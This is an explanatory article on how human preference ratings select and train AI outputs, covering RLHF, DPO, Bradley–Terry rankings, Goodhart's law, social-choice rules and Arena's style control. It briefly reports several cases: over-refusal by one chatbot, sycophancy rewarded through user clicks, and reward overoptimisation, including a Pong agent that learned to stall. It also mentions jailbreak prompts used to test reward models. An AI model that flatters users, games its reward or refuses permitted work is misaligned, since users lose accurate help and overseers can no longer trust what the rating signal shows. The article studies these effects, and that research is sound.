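# Human preference ratings as a selection signal for AI outputs, and their biases

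## How human ratings choose and train AI outputs

Human preference ratings are people's recorded judgements of an AI system's output, such as a number on a scale, a thumbs-up or a choice between two outputs. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use ratings to pick between outputs, rank models and train new ones. They rely on ratings largely because much of what people want from a chatbot, such as a clear explanation or a good short story, has no answer key that a program could check it against. Ratings are an imperfect substitute because people reward surface appeal as well as quality. Quality is how well an output meets a standard that exists independently of the rating, such as factual correctness. Surface appeal covers length, tidy formatting, flattery and other features that raise a rating without raising quality.

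### One vote and where it goes

Suppose a home baker asks a chatbot why her bread comes out dense and gets two answers side by side. Answer A is four sentences long. It gives too short a rise as the most likely cause and explains how to check by pressing the dough with a finger and seeing how fast the dent fills. She reads both and picks answer B, which praises her for baking at home and then lists ten possible causes, one of them wrong, under bold headings.

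When a user clicks to choose answer B over answer A, she casts a pairwise vote. The service can then keep B in the conversation and drop A. If two different models wrote the answers, a ranking site can record a win for one and a loss for the other. If the answers came from an old and a new version of the same product, the developer can count the vote when deciding which version to release. The developer can also store the prompt with its winner and loser and train a model on many thousands of such records, so that later answers to other questions are more like B. Through training, her preference can affect everyone who uses the next model, as well as her own conversation.

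### Kinds of rating and the people who give them

A score places a single output on a fixed scale. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model line that preceded ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked paid workers to grade the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 7 and to mark particular faults, such as invented facts or harmful advice. Scores carry a lot of information if raters agree on what a 5 means, but often they don't. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found it much easier to get consistent comparisons from people than consistent scores. Training on comparisons also worked much better than training on scores in their simulated-robot tasks, though neither was consistently better in Atari games. However, a pairwise comparison doesn't record how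 strongly the rater preferred one output to the other.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer during ordinary use of a product, without comparing it to an alternative, and only users who choose to click leave one. Engagement signals are even weaker as judgements, because they are behaviour, such as return visits or longer chats, that a company treats as a sign of approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company considers thumbs, side-by-side choices and "usage patterns" together when it tests a new version of ChatGPT on a small number of users.

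Raters also differ in what they know. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, hired through the freelance site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. These contractors mostly judged answers to prompts written by OpenAI's customers, so they had to guess what the customer wanted, and the paper acknowledges that they can guess wrong. ChatGPT users and visitors to ranking sites know what they meant by their questions but often do not know the answers. OpenAI also has internal experts spend time with each new model before launch. It describes them as experienced model designers, so their expertise is in how a model should behave rather than in subjects such as baking, law or medicine.

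### From votes to a ranking

Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, collects pairwise votes from anyone who visits. The visitor types any prompt, and the site sends it to two models whose names stay hidden until after the vote. The visitor can vote for one of the answers, choose "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting with both models before deciding. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes on models that the visitor could already identify do not count towards the ranking. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons because a crowd of strangers cannot easily share one grading standard. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people on more than 50 models.

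To turn these wins and losses into a ranking, Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each competitor $m$ a single number $\xi_m$, and the chance that $m$ beats $m'$ depends only on the gap between their numbers:

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_m - \xi_{m'})}}$$

Fitting the statistical model means finding the numbers that make the recorded votes most probable. Adding the same amount to every number doesn't change that probability, so Chiang and colleagues set one AI model's number to zero and measure the others relative to it.

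Leaderboards commonly print the results on the scale of the Elo system for chess players. One unit of $\xi$ equals about 174 Elo-style points (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10), and for a gap of $d$ points the formula becomes

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

For a 100-point gap, $10^{-0.25}$ is about 0.56, so the predicted win rate is 1/1.56, or about 64%. A 400-point gap gives 1/1.1, or 91%, which is odds of 10 to 1. Gaps add up, so if model A is rated 100 points above B, and B 100 above C, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time, even if the site has never paired them.

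A single score per model cannot show that a model wins on poems and loses on code, or that voters fall into groups with different preferences. A 64% win rate may mean that almost every voter leans slightly towards one model, or that 64% of voters always choose it, and both cases produce a 100-point gap. To account for statistical error, Chiang and colleagues use standard errors that stay valid in large samples even when the curve does not fit exactly, and they rank a model below another only if the other's confidence interval lies entirely above its own. These precautions address how precisely the score measures voters' choices, but not which qualities voters rewarded. Arena later added style control, a version of the ranking model that adjusts for length and formatting.

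### Selection without training

The simplest way to use ratings is best-of-n selection, in which a model generates n answers to the same prompt, a person or a program rates them, and the system keeps the one with the highest rating. This can have a large effect on what people see, even though the model doesn't change. The best of 16 answers is, on average, at about the 94th percentile of what the model would produce for that prompt, as ranked by the rater. Selection therefore amplifies any bias the rater has.

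The kept outputs can also become training data. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a language model wrote several revisions of a text in response to a person's written comments. The researchers scored each revision on how well it incorporated the comments, then trained a model on the best revision of each text.

Human ratings also help researchers choose between versions of a model. Ouyang and colleagues saved versions of their model during its early training and chose the final one by its score from a reward model, a second model trained to predict human ratings. By the usual measure of fit to held-out text, the models were overtrained after one pass through the data, but further passes raised both the reward model's score and the ratings that people gave. The team also used the reward model's score to choose between introductory texts for GPT-3, the older model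 used as a baseline. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before its instructions.

In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to some of its users and compares their reactions with those of users on the current version. Public leaderboards allow similar comparisons. Arena offers models under codenames before their release, and it explains in its *FAQ* that companies test many variations to find the best one. If a variant meets the company's release criteria and Arena's own policy, its score goes on the leaderboard under its official name. Arena, then called LMArena, told visitors that their votes had already changed how laboratories train models and which models they release. Arena sells evaluations to the same laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in that claim, but the codenamed trials show at least one way votes can influence a release.

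### Training on comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly. Christiano and colleagues brought the method to modern neural networks in 2017, using simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of video clips lasting one to two seconds and picked the better clip, usually within three to five seconds. From 700 comparisons, the program learned most of eight robot tasks nearly as well as a program that received the true score. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons and gave mixed results. In the most quoted result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, a task where people could recognise a good performance but nobody had a formula for one. The training took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, with the researchers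 giving the feedback themselves.

Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to a broad range of written instructions. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that their contractors had written. They then began RLHF proper by collecting comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeller ranked four to nine answers, which yielded between six and 36 pairs.

The next step is to fit the reward model. It takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$. Training lowers this loss, averaged over all pairs of a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$:

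$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, except that each score belongs to a text rather than to a competitor, as in Arena. If the reward model scores the winner one unit above the loser, it gives the vote a probability of 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the winner one unit below, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the order the labeller chose. Because the reward model takes the text as input, it can score answers that no person has seen. This makes the method affordable, but it also means that preferences raters showed on one set of prompts can carry over to others.

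Last comes the optimisation. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty holds it near its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

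Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ in the probabilities they give to possible answers, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalised. Without the penalty, the language model can move towards text that the reward model no longer rates accurately. The penalty limits overoptimisation, in which the predicted rating keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. Collecting new comparisons during training also helps limit this problem. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and the rallies went on indefinitely.

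The contractors who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. A separate group, who produced none of the data and took no screening test, agreed on 77.3%. If each comparison is simplified to a choice between two answers, people clicking at random would agree half of the time, and these rates correspond to a kappa of about 0.45 and 0.55, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is full agreement. Ouyang and colleagues call the rates quite high, and they are close to the 73% that researchers had reached among themselves in earlier work on summaries. Two labellers still disagree on roughly one comparison in four. Agreement also measures only consistency, since labellers who all like long answers will agree with each other about them.

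The labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those from the GPT-3 model with 175 billion. The held-out group had similar preferences, so the gain was not limited to the people who supplied the training data. Some measures other than preference also improved. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, the InstructGPT models made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training on ratings can therefore improve quality by a standard other than preference, although in this case the same labellers judged which information was made up.

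### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF needs a second model and a reinforcement-learning stage that Rafailov and colleagues describe as complex and often unstable. Their alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. It begins from a known mathematical fact about the objective above. For any reward $r$, the best possible model is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned round, the same equation expresses the reward through the model:

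$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ would be very expensive to compute, because it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can apply to the language model directly:

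$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Training raises the probability of winners and lowers that of losers, relative to the starting model, and gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. A smaller $\beta$ pushes the model further from its starting point. For example, if a model has become twice as likely as it was at the start to write the winner and half as likely to write the loser, then with $\beta$ at 1 it already predicts the vote with a probability of 80%, which leaves little to correct. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the same shift gives a probability of only 53%, so the loss keeps pushing the model away from its starting point.

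In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning on summaries and single-turn dialogue. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives another reason to use DPO: a reliable reward model is hard to train, and a poor one can badly harm the model that learns from it. DPO removes the reward model but still uses the same ratings, so a preference for bold headings in the comparisons affects the loss just as it would affect a reward model.

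### Where human ratings enter training in 2025 and 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on this stage of training, recommends verifiable rewards wherever the task allows them. With these, a program checks whether a mathematical answer matches or whether code passes its tests, which gives the same result every time and costs almost nothing. Learned reward models are still used for tasks such as open-ended helpfulness, which mostly can't be checked this way. Another source is AI feedback, in which a language model compares answers using criteria written by people, so human judgement goes into the criteria rather than into each comparison.

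The term RLHF is now used more loosely as a result. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, includes a stage called RLHF in which no humans rate answers. The developers took only the prompts from an older set of human comparisons and used an existing open reward model to score every answer, with a penalty on length.

The large laboratories confirm, in varying detail, that they still use preference data in training. In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic writes that it pays workers to help improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It adds that training after the initial stage aims at the values in Claude's constitution, the company's document on how the model should behave. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning", which could mean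 preferences from people, AI systems or both. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* more specifically lists "human-preference data" among the material for the later stage of training.

OpenAI gives the fullest description of how the pieces combine in its 2025 post on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. According to the post, ChatGPT models learn from a weighted set of reward signals, which take into account whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. An update in April 2025 added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In the system card for GPT-5.5 (April 2026), OpenAI mentions information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate, which could include ratings, though the card does not confirm this.

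There is no public information on how much weight human ratings carry relative to the other signals. OpenAI's post gives no weights. In December 2025, the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) at Stanford University, which grades developers on disclosure, gave xAI a score of zero for its account of how it acquires training data, according to CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*. CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* lists the same item as not disclosed because Google introduced its methods with "for example", which left open what else it does. The documents support the conclusion that Google trains on human preferences, that Anthropic pays people to supply them and that OpenAI has trained on its users' clicks, but they don't provide enough information to estimate how much those ratings shape the finished models.

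### What a rating is an answer to

The home baker's click on B could mean that she liked B, found it more useful, or thought it the better answer. She can say immediately which answer she likes, but she votes before baking the loaf that would show which is more useful. Judging which is better requires a standard, such as what a trained baker knows about dough, and a rater who can apply it. A is better by that standard because it contains no errors and identifies the most likely cause.

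Rating systems do not always keep these questions apart. In *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, Arena tells voters to choose the response "you prefer", while LMArena's earlier introduction for visitors used the phrase "better response". Ouyang and colleagues deliberately changed the question between two stages of one project. They prioritised helpfulness to the user when collecting training data, but told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, since that was what they really cared about. A labeller following the instructions could thus choose the more obliging of two answers in the first stage and the more accurate one in the second. A Bradley–Terry ranking, a reward model and DPO all receive only a winner and a loser from such a vote, with no record of the question the voter was answering.

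## What selection does when ratings and quality differ

To work out what selection does when ratings reward more than quality, suppose that the rating $R$ of an output is a sum of three parts:

$$R = Q + A + E$$

$Q$ is quality, $A$ is surface appeal, and $E$ is noise, the part of the rating that would change if another rater judged the same output or the same rater judged it on another day. Selection depends only on the total, so an output can be selected because any of the three is high.

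### Picking the best of 16

We can apply best-of-16 selection to the home baker's question, assuming that all three parts follow normal distributions (bell curves) and using one standard deviation of quality as the unit. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so if raters responded to quality alone, the kept answer would average about 1.77 units better than a typical one.

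When appeal also affects the rating, only part of the winner's advantage is quality. The expected change in quality is

$$\Delta Q = 1.77 \times \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Q,R)}{\mathrm{SD}(R)}$$

The covariance, Cov, is positive if quality and rating tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. If we ignore noise and assume that appeal varies as much as quality but independently of it, the covariance is 1 and the standard deviation of the rating is $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. Quality then rises by 1.25 instead of 1.77, and appeal also rises by 1.25. To gain 1.77 units of quality from these raters, the model would have to write about 100 answers instead of 16.

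Quality and appeal can also be negatively correlated. Praise and long lists take up room that a diagnosis could use, and the baker may dislike an accurate answer if their own habits caused the problem. Suppose appeal has twice the standard deviation of quality and a correlation of −0.6 with it. The covariance between quality and appeal is then −1.2, so the covariance between quality and the rating is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. The rating's standard deviation is 1.61, and selection lowers quality by 0.22.

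| How appeal varies among the 16 answers | Quality | Appeal | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | +1.77 | 0 | +1.77 |
| As much as quality, independently | +1.25 | +1.25 | +2.50 |
| Twice as much, independently | +0.79 | +3.16 | +3.95 |
| Twice as much, correlation −0.6 | −0.22 | +3.07 | +2.85 |

A developer who looked only at ratings would prefer the last row to the first two, even though it is the only row where the answers got worse.

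In general, selection lowers quality when the covariance between quality and the rating is negative. If noise is independent of the other parts, this happens when quality and appeal are negatively correlated and appeal varies enough relative to quality. At a correlation of −0.6, appeal has to vary more than 1.67 times as much as quality. If appeal varies less than quality, selecting on the rating still improves quality on average, however strong the negative correlation. So a bias in raters doesn't by itself make their ratings useless or harmful. The effect depends on the size of the bias relative to the differences in quality among the outputs, which may be small when all 16 answers come from the same model.

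### Goodhart's law

These results are a simple case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as the rule that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind the law, following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. The loss from 1.77 to 1.25 is an example of one of them, regressional Goodhart, which occurs whenever the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal. Appeal or noise has usually raised the winner's rating, so its quality is lower than its rating suggests.

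Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured how far quality falls behind predicted ratings, gives answer length as an example. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model learns to score long answers highly, and selection then produces longer answers that are no more informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the system being selected manipulates the measure.

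Extremal Goodhart occurs when strong selection reaches unusual outputs, for which the ordinary relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution, but one answer in 50 contains a trick that is unrelated to quality and makes raters rate the answer above any without it. A set of 16 answers usually contains no such answer, and picking the highest-rated one raises quality by about 1.30 standard deviations on average. A set of 100 usually contains at least one, and an answer with the trick then gets the highest rating, so the average rating of the chosen answer rises but the average gain in quality drops to about 0.80.

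The normal model cannot produce this reversal, because every extra unit of rating brings the same expected change in quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also treats the measure as the sum of a goal and a discrepancy. With normally distributed discrepancies, it finds only a very weak form of the law. If large discrepancies follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top-scoring cases. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent, and also constructed a heavy-tailed case in which overoptimisation occurs. It therefore matters whether raters' biases are mild and evenly spread or whether raters almost always prefer outputs with a few rare features.

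The same reasoning applies to RLHF. Let $t = 1/\beta$, the inverse of the penalty's strength, measure how hard training pushes towards a high predicted rating $r$. It follows from the formula for the best possible model that average quality changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[Q] = \mathrm{Cov}(Q, r)$$

where the covariance is taken over the answers the model gives at that stage of training. This holds for any distribution. Quality improves as long as better answers still tend to get higher predicted ratings and starts to fall when they no longer do. A test of the reward model on the starting model's answers can't show where that point lies, because training changes the answers.

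### What averaging removes

Averaging more raters makes a rating more precise, but it doesn't remove biases that the raters share. Suppose quality and appeal are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and each rater adds noise with a standard deviation of 2. Best-of-16 selection then raises quality by 0.72 units with one rater per answer, 1.20 with the average of 25 raters, and 1.25 with an unlimited number. More raters can't raise it to 1.77, the gain from selecting on quality directly, because averaging cancels only the differences between raters. One person's fondness for baking jokes disappears in a large crowd, but a liking for long answers remains if most of the crowd shares it.

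When appeal is twice as variable as quality and has a correlation of −0.6 with it, averaging more ratings makes the selected outputs worse. Selection by a single rater with the same noise lowers quality by 0.14, and selection by a crowd large enough to cancel the noise lowers it by 0.22. The loss is smaller with one rater because noise makes selection less effective. Recruiting raters with different biases, instead of more of the same raters, can help.

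### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting large numbers of voters comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, in 1785. Suppose one of two answers is correct, and each of 11 voters independently picks it with a probability of 60%. The chance that at least six of them pick it is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{11-k} \approx 0.75$$

If voters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, a majority of 17 does about as well as one expert who is right 80% of the time. A majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. When each voter is more often wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time and a majority of 101 only about 2%.

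The theorem requires votes to be independent, and a secret ballot does not ensure this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) explain that votes are correlated whenever they have common causes, such as shared evidence, shared concepts or a distracting room. In a comparison of AI outputs, all the voters read the same two texts, so a confident false statement in one of them can mislead every voter.

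They fix this by letting voters' competence vary with the circumstances. Suppose voters are right 60% of the time on seven questions in ten, but only 40% of the time on the other three, where the wrong answer reads better. A single voter is right 54% of the time overall, and a majority of 11 about 60% of the time. As the crowd grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 70%, because it becomes almost certain to be right on the easy questions and wrong on the misleading ones. A larger crowd still helps overall, but near-unanimity among a million voters is little evidence of which kind of question they faced. The same limit applies to a panel of experts who all learned from the same textbooks.

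Condorcet also assumed that there is a fact for voters to be right about, such as whether too short a rise made the bread dense. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that judgements of taste may express desires, which are neither correct nor incorrect. They add that the problem is often an ambiguous question. Voters in a presidential election might be choosing the candidate who best serves the public or the one who best satisfies their own preferences. A vote for the "better" of two answers is ambiguous in the same way. The theorem can apply once the question is made clear, provided that the standard of correctness exists before the vote and doesn't depend on it.

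### Pooling different tastes

Standard reward modelling treats disagreement between people as noise around a single true score, even when they disagree because they want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when hidden context, such as the rater's identity, affects comparisons but is not part of the reward model's input, the model ranks outputs by a voting rule called Borda count. An output's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other outputs in the set.

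Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model adjusts each score until the output's predicted average win rate equals its actual one:

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big]$$

Here $z$ is a randomly drawn rival. The right-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so an output with a higher Borda count also has a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each output any score, so real reward models match the rule only approximately.

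For example, 55% of readers might rank three short stories in the order strange, pleasant, dull, while the other 45% rank them pleasant, dull, strange. The strange story wins 55% of its comparisons with each rival, so its Borda count, the average share of comparisons it wins, is 55%. The pleasant story wins 45% against the strange one and 100% against the dull one, so its Borda count is 72.5%. A reward model fitted to these votes therefore scores the pleasant story highest, although a majority prefers the strange one. Halpern and colleagues describe this tendency as favouring broad acceptability and report the classic criticism that it rewards blandness over work that divides opinion. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failure to follow majorities among the known defects that reward models inherit from Borda.

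Whether the pleasant story is the wrong choice depends on how strongly people feel. Suppose everyone values the pleasant story at 5 and the dull one at 4, and the majority values the strange one at 10. If the minority values the strange story at 3, its average value is 6.85, so the pleasant story is the wrong winner under Borda. If the minority finds the strange story hurtful and values it at −10, its average is 1, so the pleasant story is the right winner. The votes are identical in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone when the context is hidden.

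Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' votes makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money. Borda effectively replaces each person's valuation with its rank among the alternatives, so vital information counts for little more than mildly welcome information. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that giving full weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous.

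They tested the effect on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The test used jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness votes scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness votes. A model trained on both sets, with no record of which criterion each rater had used, did so for 25%. They then trained a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, and ranked the answers by the low end of the range. This reduced the rate to 13%, while accuracy at predicting helpfulness votes fell only from 68% to 66%. The disagreement in the votes thus contained useful information that was lost when the model predicted a single score.

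The Borda winner also depends on which other outputs are in the set. Without the dull story, the strange one beats the pleasant one by 55 to 45, so adding the dull story, which nobody ranks first, makes the pleasant one win. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models, which produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the number of paraphrases in a sample can affect the scores. They also note that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. This changes the rule to Copeland's, which counts the rivals an output beats, and the strange story wins again.

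Raters who understand the rule can exploit it. If the 55% falsely rank the pleasant story last, its Borda count falls to 45% and their favourite wins. Random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one randomly drawn person, removes the incentive to lie. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as its main example of such a rule.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much pooling different users' votes can reduce average satisfaction. In their model, each user values every output between 0 and 1 and votes by a Bradley–Terry formula based on those values, where $s$ sets how reliably votes follow values. At $s = 5$, a user picks an output they value at 1 over one they value at 0 99.3% of the time. Suppose a fifth of users value output X at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value X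 at 0 and everything else at 0.1. X then wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, as does every other output, so the votes don't show that X has a higher average value, 0.20 compared with 0.08 for each rival.

If each user supplies one comparison and there are many outputs, no method can guarantee an average value closer to the best possible than a factor of

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

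which is about 2.5 at $s = 5$. Without a penalty for leaving the starting model, RLHF's worst case is worse than this but no more than the square of it, about 6.4. With the penalty, its worst case can grow exponentially with $s$. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to hold its own in comparisons against any permitted rival, achieves the factor of 2.5 in both settings. Gölz and colleagues apply the first of these RLHF results to Arena as well, because its ranking uses the same fit, so a model at the top could in principle serve the average user much less well than one below it. These bounds describe the least favourable population imaginable, and they do not estimate the loss among real users.

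Other recent work examines votes that no single score can represent. If a third of readers rank three stories A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C and two thirds C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Liu and colleagues that, under general preferences, such cycles become almost certain as the number of raters grows. They can't arise where people agree, so their importance depends on how much real preferences vary. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that always choosing one output misrepresents a population without a consensus, and proposes producing outputs in proportion to the size of the groups that favour them.

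A reward model can rank two outputs in the wrong order even when everyone prefers the same one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an example constructed by Ge and colleagues (2024), in which the model scores outputs by a weighted sum of a few features. Everyone prefers one of two nearly identical outputs, but the weights that best fit all the comparisons together score the other one higher.

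### The case for qualified judges

Condorcet's theorem and the Borda count give every voter the same weight. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the Standard of Taste* that some people judge art better than others, and that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of the good judges. He held that a good critic reasons soundly, notices fine details, has practice in the art, has compared many works and is free from prejudice.

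Hume illustrates delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a large barrel. One finds it good apart from a hint of leather, the other apart from a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them. When the barrel is empty, an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom, which shows that both men had tasted something real that the others missed. Developers can check raters similarly, by planting known errors in outputs and recording who finds them.

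Practice matters because first impressions mislead. Hume writes that "florid and superficial" beauty pleases at first but soon loses its charm, and he recommends going through a work more than once before judging it. Someone who votes after one quick reading is relying on a first impression, whatever their training, so part of the advantage Hume attributes to critics may come from the time they spend.

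One objection is that the argument is circular, because it defines the best works as those that good critics admire and good critics as those who admire the best works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* explains that Hume can escape the circle by identifying critics through the five marks, but someone then has to judge whether a critic's taste is delicate enough, which raises the same problem. Hume replies that whether a person has these qualities is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence like any other.

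Critics' standards may also be only those of a social group. Hume gives this suspicion some support when he says that a coarse painting would fill "a peasant or Indian" with admiration, and that people of delicate taste gain an influence in society that spreads their approval to others. A sceptic can read this as an account of how an educated class turns its own preferences into the standard. On this reading, critics' ratings also have an appeal term in the model above, such as a liking for the conventions they learned in training. Because critics share this liking, averaging more of their ratings will not remove it.

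Hume's best defence is the test of time. Homer pleased readers in ancient Athens and Rome and still pleased them in Paris and London, and agreement between such different societies is less likely to come from a shared fashion. This agreement isn't fully independent evidence, since European schools taught Homer because earlier critics had admired him. The test also takes too long to be of much use to a developer choosing between two chatbot answers.

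Hume accepted that some differences of taste are nobody's fault, and he thought no standard could settle them. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. A reward model fitted to the votes of readers of all three ages would still have to give each author a score.

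## What millions of arena votes reward

Whether selecting on ratings raises quality depends on how much answers differ in surface appeal and whether the more appealing answers also tend to be better. The largest body of evidence on this comes from archives of arena votes. Each record lists the two models and the winner, usually with the answers or measurements of them, so researchers can look for features that winning answers share. Most archives lack an independent judgement of which answer was better, so researchers can use them to show that voters tend to choose longer answers, but not whether the voters were wrong to do so.

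### Style control

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked near the top of Arena, which surprised people who expected the ranking to follow peak ability. The Interconnects newsletter article *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* reviewed some of its contests with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and noted that GPT-4o-mini used many lists and line breaks and that Claude refused slightly too many requests.

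That August, the research organisation LMSYS, which then ran Arena, introduced style control. The method, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) sets out, adds four features to the Bradley–Terry model: an answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. If $f_k(A)$ is the amount of feature $k$ in answer A, the model becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\xi_A - \xi_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4}\gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_k(A)-f_k(B)}{f_k(A)+f_k(B)}\right)$$

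As before, $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ are the scores of the models that wrote the answers. Each weight $\gamma_k$ measures how strongly feature $k$ goes with winning, and fitting estimates the weights along with the scores. Dividing by the sum makes each difference relative, so 520 tokens against 500 gives 0.02, and 40 against 20 gives 0.33. Normalising puts the four features on a common scale.

Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, while the three formatting features had weights between 0.019 and 0.031. Being longer by one standard deviation multiplies an answer's odds of winning by $e^{0.249}$, or 1.28, so if two models have equal scores and format their answers alike, the one with the longer answer is predicted to win about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the list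 weight then included part of the effect of length.

With all four features in the statistical model, GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth place to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell from sixth to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th, and the top-ranked version of ChatGPT stayed first. On a subset of harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first.

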